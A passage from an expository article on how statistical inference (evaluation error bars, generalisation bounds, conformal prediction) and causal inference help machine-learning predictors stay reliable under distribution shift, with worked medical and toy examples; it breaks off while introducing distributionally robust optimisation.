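# Causal and statistical inference as foundations for trustworthy machine learning

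## What do statistical inference and causal inference each offer a learning system?

Machine learning is the construction of computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. The most common product is a predictor, which takes inputs such as a patient's age and symptoms and guesses an outcome such as a diagnosis. Developers usually test a predictor on data similar to the data they built it from, then use it in places and years where the data differ. Two older disciplines are relevant to whether it will still work there. Statistical inference studies what conclusions a sample of data supports and how uncertain they are, while causal inference studies what happens when something changes. One research programme holds that nobody should rely on a learning system unless it is built on both.

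### Learning from examples

In the standard setting, supervised learning, the developer has m examples, each pairing some inputs x with the outcome y that went with them. A loss function ℓ puts a cost on each prediction; in the simplest case a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer 0. The developer wants a predictor f with low *risk*, which is its expected loss on the distribution P that produces the data:

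R(f) = E[ℓ(Y, f(X))], where (X, Y) follows P.

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody knows P. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, set out the usual way round the difficulty. The developer takes the average loss on the examples in hand,

(1/m) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

and chooses the predictor that makes this average smallest. That is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. If the examples come from several sources, plain ERM pools them. A hospital that tries ten diagnostic rules on last year's records and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes has done ERM by hand, and the training of a neural network is usually the same procedure with a vastly larger stock of candidate rules.

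A rule with a low average loss on old cases can still have a high average loss on new ones. The two are linked by the assumption that all cases, past and future, are independent draws from one fixed distribution (independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d."). Under that assumption, and with a suitable limit on the set of candidate rules, ERM's performance gets arbitrarily close to that of the best rule in the set as the sample grows. This holds for any distribution, so the developer of a diagnostic rule does not need a theory of disease.

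Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that "all bets are off" without the assumption that data in use follow the same distribution as the training data. Their example is a vision system that recognises cows accurately but misses a cow on a beach, because cows and beaches seldom appeared together in its training pictures. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) likewise says that predictors with enough data and sensible built-in assumptions generalise well while the distribution stays the same, but usually do much worse once the conditions of use change.

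### Three kinds of shift

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data on which the predictor is used. An *environment* (many papers say "domain") is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, state or year, and the *target environment* is the one where the predictor will be used. Researchers usually classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y has changed.

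Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the distribution of outcomes given inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but a pedestrian still has the same label.

Under *label shift*, the distribution of outcomes, P(Y), changes while the distribution of inputs given outcomes, P(X | Y), stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is more common at one hospital than at another but has the same symptoms at both. The predictor still needs correcting, because a patient with a given symptom is more likely to have the disease where the disease is more common.

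*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y | X), which can happen when people redefine the outcome. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. Two patients with identical records a few months apart could therefore have different labels. The categories overlap somewhat because label shift normally changes P(Y | X) too. Butler and colleagues use the term concept shift only when P(X) has not changed.

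Pure cases are rare in medicine because several parts of the distribution tend to change together. A harder problem is that the classification describes how the distribution changed but not why. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis predictor that works well at the hospital where it was developed but fails at another. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently there and apply importance weighting, which gives more weight to the training patients who most resemble the new ones, but this barely helps. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which produces different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is to calibrate the instruments. A change in P(Y | X) can likewise come from an altered mechanism, a change in some unrecorded common cause, or a change in which patients get into the records. The statistics may look alike in all these cases, but the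 remedies differ.

### A small causal model

Causal inference supplies a vocabulary for saying where a change came in. *LUCAS and LUCAP* describes a toy data set about lung cancer whose makers invented every probability in it, which has the advantage that all the causes are known. Five of its twelve variables are enough here. A *structural causal model* gives one equation for each:

- smoking := f₁(U₁)
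- yellow fingers := f₂(smoking, U₂)
- lung cancer := f₃(smoking, U₃)
- allergy := f₄(U₄)
- cough := f₅(lung cancer, allergy, U₅)

Each U is noise, standing for everything the model leaves out. The sign := marks that the equation runs one way only: smoking helps to produce cancer, and solving the equation backwards would not make cancer produce smoking. The same information fits in a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects:

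yellow fingers ← smoking → lung cancer → cough ← allergy

If lung cancer is the outcome to predict, smoking is a *causal parent*, meaning a direct cause, and cough is an *anti-causal feature*, meaning an input that is an effect of the outcome. Predicting an outcome from its effects is common. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of handwritten digit recognition, where the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image and the program infers the intention from the image.

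Smoking is also a *confounder* of yellow fingers and lung cancer, a common cause that makes the two go together though neither affects the other. With the toy probabilities, 83% of people with yellow fingers have lung cancer, against 42% of people without, so a predictor can validly use finger colour. Now suppose someone scrubs everybody's fingers clean. This is an *intervention*, an outside change to how a variable comes about, written do(yellow fingers = no). In the model, it replaces the second equation with a constant and deletes the arrow from smoking to the fingers. The rate of lung cancer is then 74%, the same as in the whole population before the scrubbing, rather than the 42% found among people whose fingers were already clean.

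The 74% is easy to work out because the equations are given. With real data, such a quantity can be worked out only if it is *identifiable*, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely.

An environment is added to the graph as one more marker, with an arrow to each variable that is produced differently in different environments. Suppose one in three patients at the first hospital has the allergy, and a second hospital serves a region where nine in ten people do. The arrow from "hospital" then goes only to allergy. Among non-smokers, the chance of lung cancer is 33% at both hospitals. Among non-smokers with a cough, it is 58% at the first and 45% at the second, because a larger share of the coughs at the second come from the allergy. A predictor that uses smoking alone is an *invariant predictor* across these two hospitals, because the relation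 between its input and the outcome is the same at both. Adding cough to the predictor without a record of allergies makes that relation differ between the hospitals, so the predictor is no longer invariant.

A symptom can sometimes be a safe predictor, and in this example a record of each patient's allergy would make the cough usable again at both hospitals. Causes can also be unsafe. If the second hospital stood beside an asbestos works, the causal diagram would have an arrow from hospital to lung cancer, and the relation between smoking and lung cancer would change too. Direct causes are distinctive because they still predict an outcome when every variable except the outcome is manipulated. One version of the toy data does this for lung cancer, and only its direct causes remain predictive. The makers of the data add that such manipulation is seldom possible in a real experiment.

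### What "trustworthy" covers

Writers in this field use "trustworthy" to cover several properties, and their lists differ. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) considers fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness, meaning performance that holds up across environments. The textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues adds uncertainty. A predictor with all these properties should stay accurate when conditions change, and its stated confidence should match how often it is right. Its output should not depend in unacceptable ways on attributes such as sex or race, or reveal whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Its users should be able to find out which inputs led to a prediction.

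*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, has a longer list that also includes safety, security and accountability. It treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for the other characteristics, and under that heading it warns against systems that generalise poorly beyond their training.

*Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) examines where trust can break down in a data analysis. An analyst translates a real-world goal into a goal on the available training data, and then into a mathematical problem, chooses an algorithm to solve it, and runs code that implements the algorithm. Distribution shift arises at the first step. The mathematics, algorithm and code can all be correct even when the training data poorly represent the patients the hospital wants to treat.

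### The programme and its camps

The programme makes two claims, and a reader can accept either without the other.

A learning system needs valid statements of uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) begins by asking what a model must have to earn human trust, and observes that every model has limits and that the sensors behind its data only approximate the world. Statistics can quantify the resulting uncertainty. Instead of a single diagnosis, a developer can offer a prediction set, a short list meant to contain the true diagnosis in, say, 90% of cases. The share of cases in which it does is its *coverage*. Such numbers refer to cases from a stated distribution, however. In the toy example, "58%" is a valid statement about a coughing non-smoker at the first hospital but is wrong at the second.

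The other claim is therefore that a system needs knowledge of which relations survive a change. Fokoué (2026) gives the strongest form of this claim in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, with a theorem meant to show that any algorithm with guarantees outside its training distribution must encode causal structure. The theorem shows less than claimed, because its proof treats a feature as causal whenever its relation to the outcome never changes, so most of the conclusion is already in the definitions.

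Relations can be stable without being causal, so whether a correlation counts as *spurious* depends on the definition used. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal and arises from chance or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 machine learning papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition, while 126 judged a correlation by whether it generalises to new data. In their example, the tides and the brightness of the night are correlated because both follow the moon. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense because neither affects the other, but it is not spurious in the second sense because each will go on predicting the other.

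In prediction, the problematic correlations are those that help in training but don't come from a mechanism that is reliable elsewhere. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia detector, trained on chest X-rays from American hospitals, that learned to detect the metal token technicians place on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals placed the token slightly differently, and its position helped predict the disease.

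Binkyte and colleagues defend a milder version of the causal claim. They accept that purely statistical methods may be enough when a developer has a single objective and few changes are possible, such as one known covariate shift. They argue that causal knowledge becomes necessary when a system must meet several requirements at once.

Some researchers doubt that the two disciplines are separate. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) treats causal machine learning as statistical learning applied to causal problems. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that ordinary probability models can answer causal questions without special notation, and cites a long disagreement about this between Judea Pearl, who introduced the do() notation, and the statistician Andrew Gelman. The choice of notation probably matters less than either side suggests. With either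 notation, someone still has to specify what an intervention changes and what it leaves alone, and observations from a single environment are not enough to determine that.

The larger disagreement is over where reliability should come from. Causal theorists want predictors that rest on mechanisms, on the intuition that mechanisms stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) traces this intuition to around 2009 or 2010. Statisticians prefer guarantees that hold for every distribution and need few assumptions, chiefly that the cases are independent draws from the same source. Empiricists trust empirical risk minimization (ERM) on broad data and use benchmarks to judge what works.

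No approach can do without assumptions about the target environment. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) points out that a developer with no data from that environment must assume that some statistical regularity carries over from the training environments. Researchers disagree about which regularities are safe to assume. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, take the empiricist side. They accept the causal theorems but doubt that the assumptions hold in the kinds of tabular data they study, and they leave it to proponents of causal methods to produce real data sets on which those methods perform better.

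## What can statistics guarantee when deployment resembles the training data?

Statistics gives its strongest guarantees when a predictor is deployed in the environment that produced its training data and the i.i.d. assumption holds. Statistical theory then lets us infer the predictor's risk from its errors on a sample and state the probability that the inference is wrong.

### A test score is an estimate

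Suppose a language model answers 900 of 1,000 held-out questions correctly, "held-out" meaning that the developer kept them out of training. Another 1,000 questions from the same source would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The quantity of interest is the accuracy on that whole population, and the standard error measures how far a sample's score typically falls from it:

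SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) ≈ 0.0095.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. Here that is about 1.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9%. If many testers each drew their own 1,000 questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy.

This calculation needs independent questions, and many tests don't have them. Reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of them wrong. In the extreme case of 100 passages with ten questions each, where the model gets either all ten right or all ten wrong, the test holds only 100 independent results. The interval widens to plus or minus 5.9 points. For cases in between, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions i and j from the same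 cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, against 0.44 without the correction. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. On a third test, RACE-H, the correction hardly mattered (0.51 against 0.46).

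The factor 1.96 comes from a normal approximation that is only good for large samples, so it is less reliable for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, which would imply certainty. The Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, instead runs from 84% to 100%. Small tests are common where experts have to write the questions. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, places OpenAI's GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, with an interval from the 86th to the 100th.

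Comparing two models is easier if both answer the same questions. The tester subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, and much of the noise cancels because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. In Miller's worked example, a test still needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of three points, so a two-point lead on a few hundred questions is weak evidence that one model is better. Comparing more models increases the risk of chance findings because there are more pairs to test; six models make fifteen pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired and clustered methods to such cases.

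### Bounds from the training data

The same interval would be misleading if the developer computed it on the training examples, because empirical risk minimisation picks a predictor precisely for doing well on them. A generalisation bound allows for this selection. Let R̂(f) be a predictor's average loss on m training examples, with each loss between 0 and 1. For one predictor chosen before anyone sees the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample makes it look better than it is by t or more:

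P(R(f) − R̂(f) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2mt²).

Now let there be K candidates. The chance that the sample flatters at least one of them by t is no more than the sum of the separate chances, K exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((ln K + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

The inequality holds for all the candidates at once, so it holds for whichever one the developer chooses. A hospital that tests ten diagnostic rules on 1,000 records can be 95% confident that the chosen rule's true error rate is at most 5.1 points above its error rate on those records. With a million rules, the margin grows to just 9.2 points, because it depends on K through log K.

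Neural networks have far more candidates than that. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 adjustable parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, K is 2 to the power of about 53 million and the margin is roughly 19. The bound is true but uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

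Counting the candidates more carefully would not have made the bound useful. Zhang and colleagues replaced the image labels with random ones and trained the same network again. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on new ones, no better than guessing among ten classes. With the true labels and no explicit measures against overfitting, it reached 100% and 85.75%. A bound that depends only on the set of candidates and the number of examples must give the same margin in both cases, and that margin has to be about 90 points to be valid for the random labels.

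*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives each candidate predictor f its own weight P(f), fixed before seeing the data, with the weights summing to at most 1. The proof then allows predictor f a failure probability of P(f)δ, and ln K in the bound becomes ln(1/P(f)). Equal weights give the earlier formula. If the weight is 2 to the power −L, where L is the number of bits in a compressed description of the predictor, a network that compresses well has a small margin however many other networks the developer could have trained. Wilson cites a bound of this type which guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

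*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi et al., 2023) gave the first informative bounds for pretrained language models. The tightest bounds for models with billions of parameters come from *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026). In this method, a "student" model generates candidate text for its own training, a "teacher" model trained on real data selects which candidates to use, and the compressed description records only those selections. The bounds get tighter as models grow, provided the training data grow in proportion.

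Wilson concludes that deep learning never required a rethinking of generalisation, but says it is still unclear why larger networks compress better. These compression-based bounds are more interesting in theory than useful in practice. Qiu and colleagues' bounds apply to the student model and cover how well it predicts the next piece of text, rather than whether its answers are correct. A developer who can set aside 10,000 independent test cases can estimate the error rate to within a percentage point without any theory of compression.

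### Calibration and prediction sets

A doctor may need to know how sure to be about one patient, and a low error rate does not help with that. A predictor that outputs probabilities is *calibrated* if those probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, the outcome occurs in 70% of the cases where a calibrated predictor outputs 70%. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. In the toy lung cancer population, where 74% of people have the disease, a predictor that outputs 74% for everyone is calibrated but useless for telling patients apart. A predictor that outputs 83% for people with yellow fingers and 42% for the rest is also calibrated, and more informative. Developers check calibration by grouping held-out cases with similar predicted probabilities and comparing each group's average prediction with how often the outcome occurred. Those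 frequencies are estimates, so an observed frequency of 70% in a group of 100 cases has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

Split conformal prediction gives a guarantee even when the predictor's probabilities are badly calibrated. To get prediction sets with at least 90% coverage, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Train a predictor on one part of the data, and keep 99 other examples for calibration.
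2. Give each of the 99 examples a score that is high when the predictor did badly on it. For a diagnosis, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores and call the 90th smallest q.
4. For a new patient, compute the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were the true one, and put every diagnosis with a score of q or less into the set.

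The proof requires only that the 99 calibration cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If there are no ties, the new patient's score for the true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The set contains the true diagnosis when this score is no larger than q, which happens when its rank is 90 or lower and so has probability 90/100. Ties can only raise the coverage. In general, with n calibration scores and target coverage 1 − α, the developer takes as q the calibration score whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

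The argument does not depend on how good the predictor is. A poor predictor still achieves 90% coverage, but its prediction sets are too large to be of much use. If the new patients come from a different distribution, the ranking argument fails, although weighting the calibration scores can sometimes repair it.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over patients, but a hospital calibrates once, and its coverage then depends on the 99 cases it used. For independent cases without ties, long-run coverage varies between samples of that size with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation falls to about one point.

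### Average coverage and individual patients

The more serious limitation is that the guarantee averages over patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, using intervals with 95% coverage. The intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still meet the guarantee, if those patients are 5% of the total and the intervals are right for everyone else. Developers who can name the groups in advance can solve this problem by calibrating separately within each one, but they need enough calibration cases from every group.

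Patients would like more than this, namely 95% coverage for people with exactly their own characteristics x:

P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) ≥ 0.95 for every distribution and almost every x.

When the characteristics x vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee a chosen coverage rate at every x for every data distribution. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, showing that any method with this guarantee would produce prediction intervals of infinite expected length at almost every x.

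The reason is that, for any patient x and any outcome y, however extreme, some distribution matches the true one everywhere except in a tiny region around x, where the outcome is always y. If the region is small enough, a sample will almost certainly contain nobody from it, so the method receives the same data under both distributions and produces the same interval. The guarantee must also hold under the altered distribution, so the interval at x must contain y with a probability of at least about 95%. The expected length of the interval is the sum (strictly, the integral) of these probabilities over all possible outcomes, so it is infinite.

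A natural compromise is to require 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to use intervals with 99.5% coverage overall, because a method that misses only 0.5% of patients can miss at most 5% of any tenth of them. Barber and colleagues prove that any method that works without assumptions about the distribution must produce intervals essentially as long on average. Useful guarantees for individuals therefore require either an assumption that similar patients have similar outcomes or a shorter list of groups that matter.

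### Equal scores, different predictors

Two predictors can have the same held-out score, with narrow intervals around it, and still behave differently on unfamiliar cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. In their simplest example, an epidemic model, infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts identify this difference but not β and D separately, so pairs of values that fit the early data equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

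Underspecification is a different failure from the cow on the beach. In the cow example, relying on the background improves accuracy on the training distribution, so choosing the predictor with the best score favours the wrong one. In an underspecified problem, a predictor that would transfer well scores as highly as the others, so the held-out test cannot distinguish it from them.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in real systems by training each system repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting values. They confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal, then ran stress tests on deliberately altered or unfamiliar inputs. Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation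 of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images poorly predicted its score on the altered ones.

Language models with nearly the same score on a task can differ in what they have learned about gender. Researchers trained the model BERT from scratch five times and adapted each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 versions scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. But the correlation between how differently a version treated "he" and "she" for each occupation and the share of women in that occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

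In medicine, ten versions of a system that detects eye disease in retinal photographs varied more on a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Two of them had almost identical calibration on each of the four camera types used in training but clearly different calibration on the new one. The evidence of differences between versions of a skin-condition classifier was weaker. Their accuracy varied on some skin types, but most of that variation was consistent with sampling noise, and the analysis was exploratory.

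Pixelation lowered the average image classifier's accuracy by 56 points, far more than the differences between copies, so most of the drop came from a weakness they all shared. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation between copies was only 0.2 points. However, changing the seed produces only a small part of the range of models a training procedure might return, and D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying other arbitrary choices would reveal larger differences.

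More held-out data from the same source would not help a developer choose between predictors that have equal risk on that source. The developer needs data from elsewhere or an explicitly stated requirement, which need not reduce accuracy. One of the systems, which predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, relied partly on the time of day staff ordered blood tests, which may differ between hospitals. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time stamps did just as well on the held-out data.

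## How far can statistical methods alone go when the data change?

Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 5% of patients in group A and 20% of patients in group B. In the training environment, 90% of patients belong to A and 10% to B, so the model's overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. In the target environment, 40% belong to A and 60% to B, so the rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%. The overall error rate more than doubles, although the model does no worse in either group. If only the mix has changed, a developer can calculate the 14% without any diagnoses from the target environment. Statisticians have extended this correction to prediction sets, and they have other methods for shifts that can't be described as exactly.

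### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the expected loss at each input x is the same in both environments, and only the frequency of x differs. The target risk is therefore

R_target(f) = Σ p_target(x) E[ℓ | x] = Σ p_train(x) w(x) E[ℓ | x], where w(x) = p_target(x)/p_train(x).

The last sum is an average over the training environment, with each loss multiplied by the ratio w(x), called the *importance weight*. In the example, the weight is 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 for group A and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for group B, so the weighted error is 0.9 × 0.44 × 5% + 0.1 × 6 × 20% = 14%. A developer can also minimise the weighted average loss in training instead of the unweighted one, which favours predictors that do well on group B.

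The correction costs precision, because a few heavily weighted cases dominate the average. The rule of thumb that Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use for this loss is an effective sample size of

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For 1,000 test patients, 900 from A and 100 from B, this comes to about 265. The rule slightly overstates the precision of the weighted estimate here. A sample of 265 patients from the target environment would estimate the 14% with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, while the weighted estimate has a standard error of 2.4 points, because nearly all its uncertainty comes from the 100 patients in group B.

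If group B had been 1% of the training environment, its weight would have been 60, and the 1,000 test patients would have given an estimate about as precise as one from 28 patients in the target environment. If group B had been absent, its weight would have been undefined because the denominator would have been zero. Importance weighting requires *overlap*, meaning that every kind of case in the target environment also occurs in training. Overlap is harder to achieve with more inputs, since fewer training patients resemble a given new patient on all of them.

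With many inputs, the developer also has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from target inputs. If the classifier gives x a probability c(x) of coming from the target environment, the weight is proportional to c(x)/(1 − c(x)). This method needs inputs from the target environment but no outcomes. It fails when the classifier gives a probability of 1, because the weight is then infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues found that a random forest, one kind of classifier, did this in about 2% of cases, so they capped the probabilities at 0.99.

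Even accurate weights do not protect against concept shift. If the error rate in group B rises to 30% in the target environment, perhaps because staff there record symptoms differently, the true risk is 20% but the weighted estimate is still 14%.

### Correcting for label shift

The same numbers can illustrate label shift. Suppose group A is healthy patients, group B is patients with the disease, and each disease state produces the same symptoms everywhere. The weights are again 0.44 and 6, but they now depend on the outcome, so the developer cannot calculate them by counting patients in each group if outcomes have not been recorded.

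The model's own predictions supply the missing count. In training, it flags 5% of healthy patients as ill and 80% of ill ones. If a share π of target patients is ill, the share it flags there should be

0.05 × (1 − π) + 0.8 × π.

If the model flags half of them, solving the equation gives π = 0.6. With more than two outcomes, there is one equation for each, and the developer can solve them together unless the model's predictions fail to separate some outcomes. If the model flagged healthy and ill patients equally often, the developer could not determine π.

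The developer can then correct individual predictions with Bayes' rule. The odds of illness have risen from 10:90 to 60:40, so the developer multiplies the odds in each prediction by 13.5. A predicted 20% chance of illness becomes 77%.

The method attributes any change in the share of flagged patients to a change in how common the disease is. Suppose the share of patients who are ill is still 10%, but a new scanner makes the model flag 30% of healthy patients. The model then flags 35% of all patients, and the method wrongly estimates that 40% are ill.

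In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) compared 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks with real shifts, which usually combine several types of shift. Accuracy tended to fall further where outcome frequencies had changed more, and training methods meant for label shift did not remove this pattern. But those methods had no data from the target environment, so the result is little evidence about a correction that uses the model's predictions there.

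### Prediction sets under shift

Coverage falls in the same way as accuracy. Suppose a developer calibrates prediction sets to 90% coverage, and they contain the true diagnosis for 92% of group A and 72% of group B. In training, where 90% of patients are in group A, average coverage is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%. In the target environment, where only 40% are in group A, it is 0.4 × 92% + 0.6 × 72% = 80%.

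Tibshirani and colleagues adapted the ranking argument behind split conformal prediction to covariate shift. Suppose 99 calibration cases and one new case are shuffled together. If all 100 are exchangeable, each has a 1/100 probability of being the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability for case i is wᵢ/Σw, because the new case is more likely to be of a kind common in the target environment.

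The developer therefore gives each calibration score its share of the total weight, and assigns the new patient's share to an infinitely high score because the patient's true score is unknown. The threshold q is the lowest score for which the shares of all scores up to and including it add up to at least 90%. If the weights are correct, coverage is at least 90% for any predictor.

With 89 calibration cases from group A and ten from B, a new patient from B holds 5.7% of the total weight, compared with 1% without weighting. If only one of the 99 calibration cases came from B, the new patient would hold 10.8%. The finite scores would then hold less than 90% of the weight, so the set would have to include every possible diagnosis. Such a set is useless, but the developer can tell from it that the calibration data contain too few patients from B.

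Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with five inputs such as air speed and the angle of the wing. They split the data at random 5,000 times and resampled the test cases to shift the distribution of two inputs. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of unshifted cases and 82.2% of shifted ones. Weighting restored coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Coverage varied more from split to split than without a shift, by the amount expected from the smaller effective sample size. The test favoured the method because resampling by input guarantees that P(Y | X) stays the same, and because there were only five inputs.

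*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) examines harder cases, where the true weights have no upper limit or the developer must learn them. Coverage can then fall well below the target. The paper proposes capping the weights and aiming for coverage slightly above the target, which restores the guarantee under covariate shift.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, asked how much coverage a developer can lose when the shift is of an unknown kind. The developer chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, for instance a lower weight for older cases. If the cases are independent, then

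loss of coverage ≤ 2 Σ w̃ᵢ d(Zᵢ, Z_new), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + Σ wⱼ).

Here Zᵢ is a calibration case with its outcome, Z_new is the new case, and d is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Setting every weight to 1 gives a bound for ordinary conformal prediction.

In the example, a patient has a 10% probability of belonging to group B in training and a 60% probability in the target environment, so the distance is at least 0.5 and the bound is about 99 percentage points. A sharper version compares the distributions of the conformal scores instead of the whole cases. Since coverage is 92% in group A and 72% in group B, the score distributions of the two groups must be at least 0.2 apart. If they are exactly 0.2 apart, the training and target mixtures are 0.1 apart and the bound is about 20 points, compared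 with a true loss of 10 points.

A developer without outcomes from the target environment cannot calculate either distance, so the bound is mainly useful for choosing weights. Cases collected under conditions unlike the present ones should get less weight. On records of Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% coverage for a long stretch, while intervals that gave more weight to recent data stayed close to 90%. However, lower weights leave fewer effective cases and so tend to widen the intervals. In the extreme case, setting all weights to zero reduces the bound on lost coverage to zero but makes every interval infinitely long.

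### A bound on the risk in a new environment

The best-known bound on risk itself, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010, also depends on a distance between environments. It covers predictors that classify cases, with a loss of 1 for each error. For every predictor f in the set of candidates,

R_target(f) ≤ R_train(f) + D + λ.

- R_train(f) is the predictor's risk in the training environment, which a held-out test estimates.
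- D measures how much the inputs have changed, as far as the candidates are sensitive to it. Any two candidates disagree on some share of cases in each environment. D is the largest difference between those two shares, over all pairs of candidates.
- λ is the lowest value of R_train(g) + R_target(g) that any single candidate g achieves. It is small if at least one candidate would do well in both environments.

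To prove the bound, let g be the candidate that achieves λ. In the target environment, f can err only where g errs or where the two disagree, so R_target(f) is at most R_target(g) plus their disagreement rate there. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in training by at most D. In training, they can disagree only where at least one errs, so their disagreement rate there is at most R_train(f) + R_train(g). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

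A developer can estimate D from inputs alone, but measuring λ requires outcomes from the target environment. λ can be large even when D and the training error are small. Suppose the training and target environments have identical inputs but opposite outcomes. D is then zero, and a predictor that errs on 6.5% of training cases errs on 93.5% of target cases. The bound still holds, because λ is 1 for any set of candidates.

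The bound can be very loose even when λ is small. If the candidates include two predictors that agree throughout group A and disagree throughout group B, D is at least 0.5, and the bound for the diagnostic model is at least 56.5% when its true risk is 14%. A developer can reduce D by dropping inputs that differ between the environments. But this leaves fewer candidates, so the best of them may do worse and λ may rise by an amount the developer can't measure without target outcomes.

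### Preparing for the worst case

*Distributionally robust optimisation* makes the distance part of the training method. The developer specifies a set U of distributions that the target environment might have, and chooses the predictor whose worst risk over the set is lowest:

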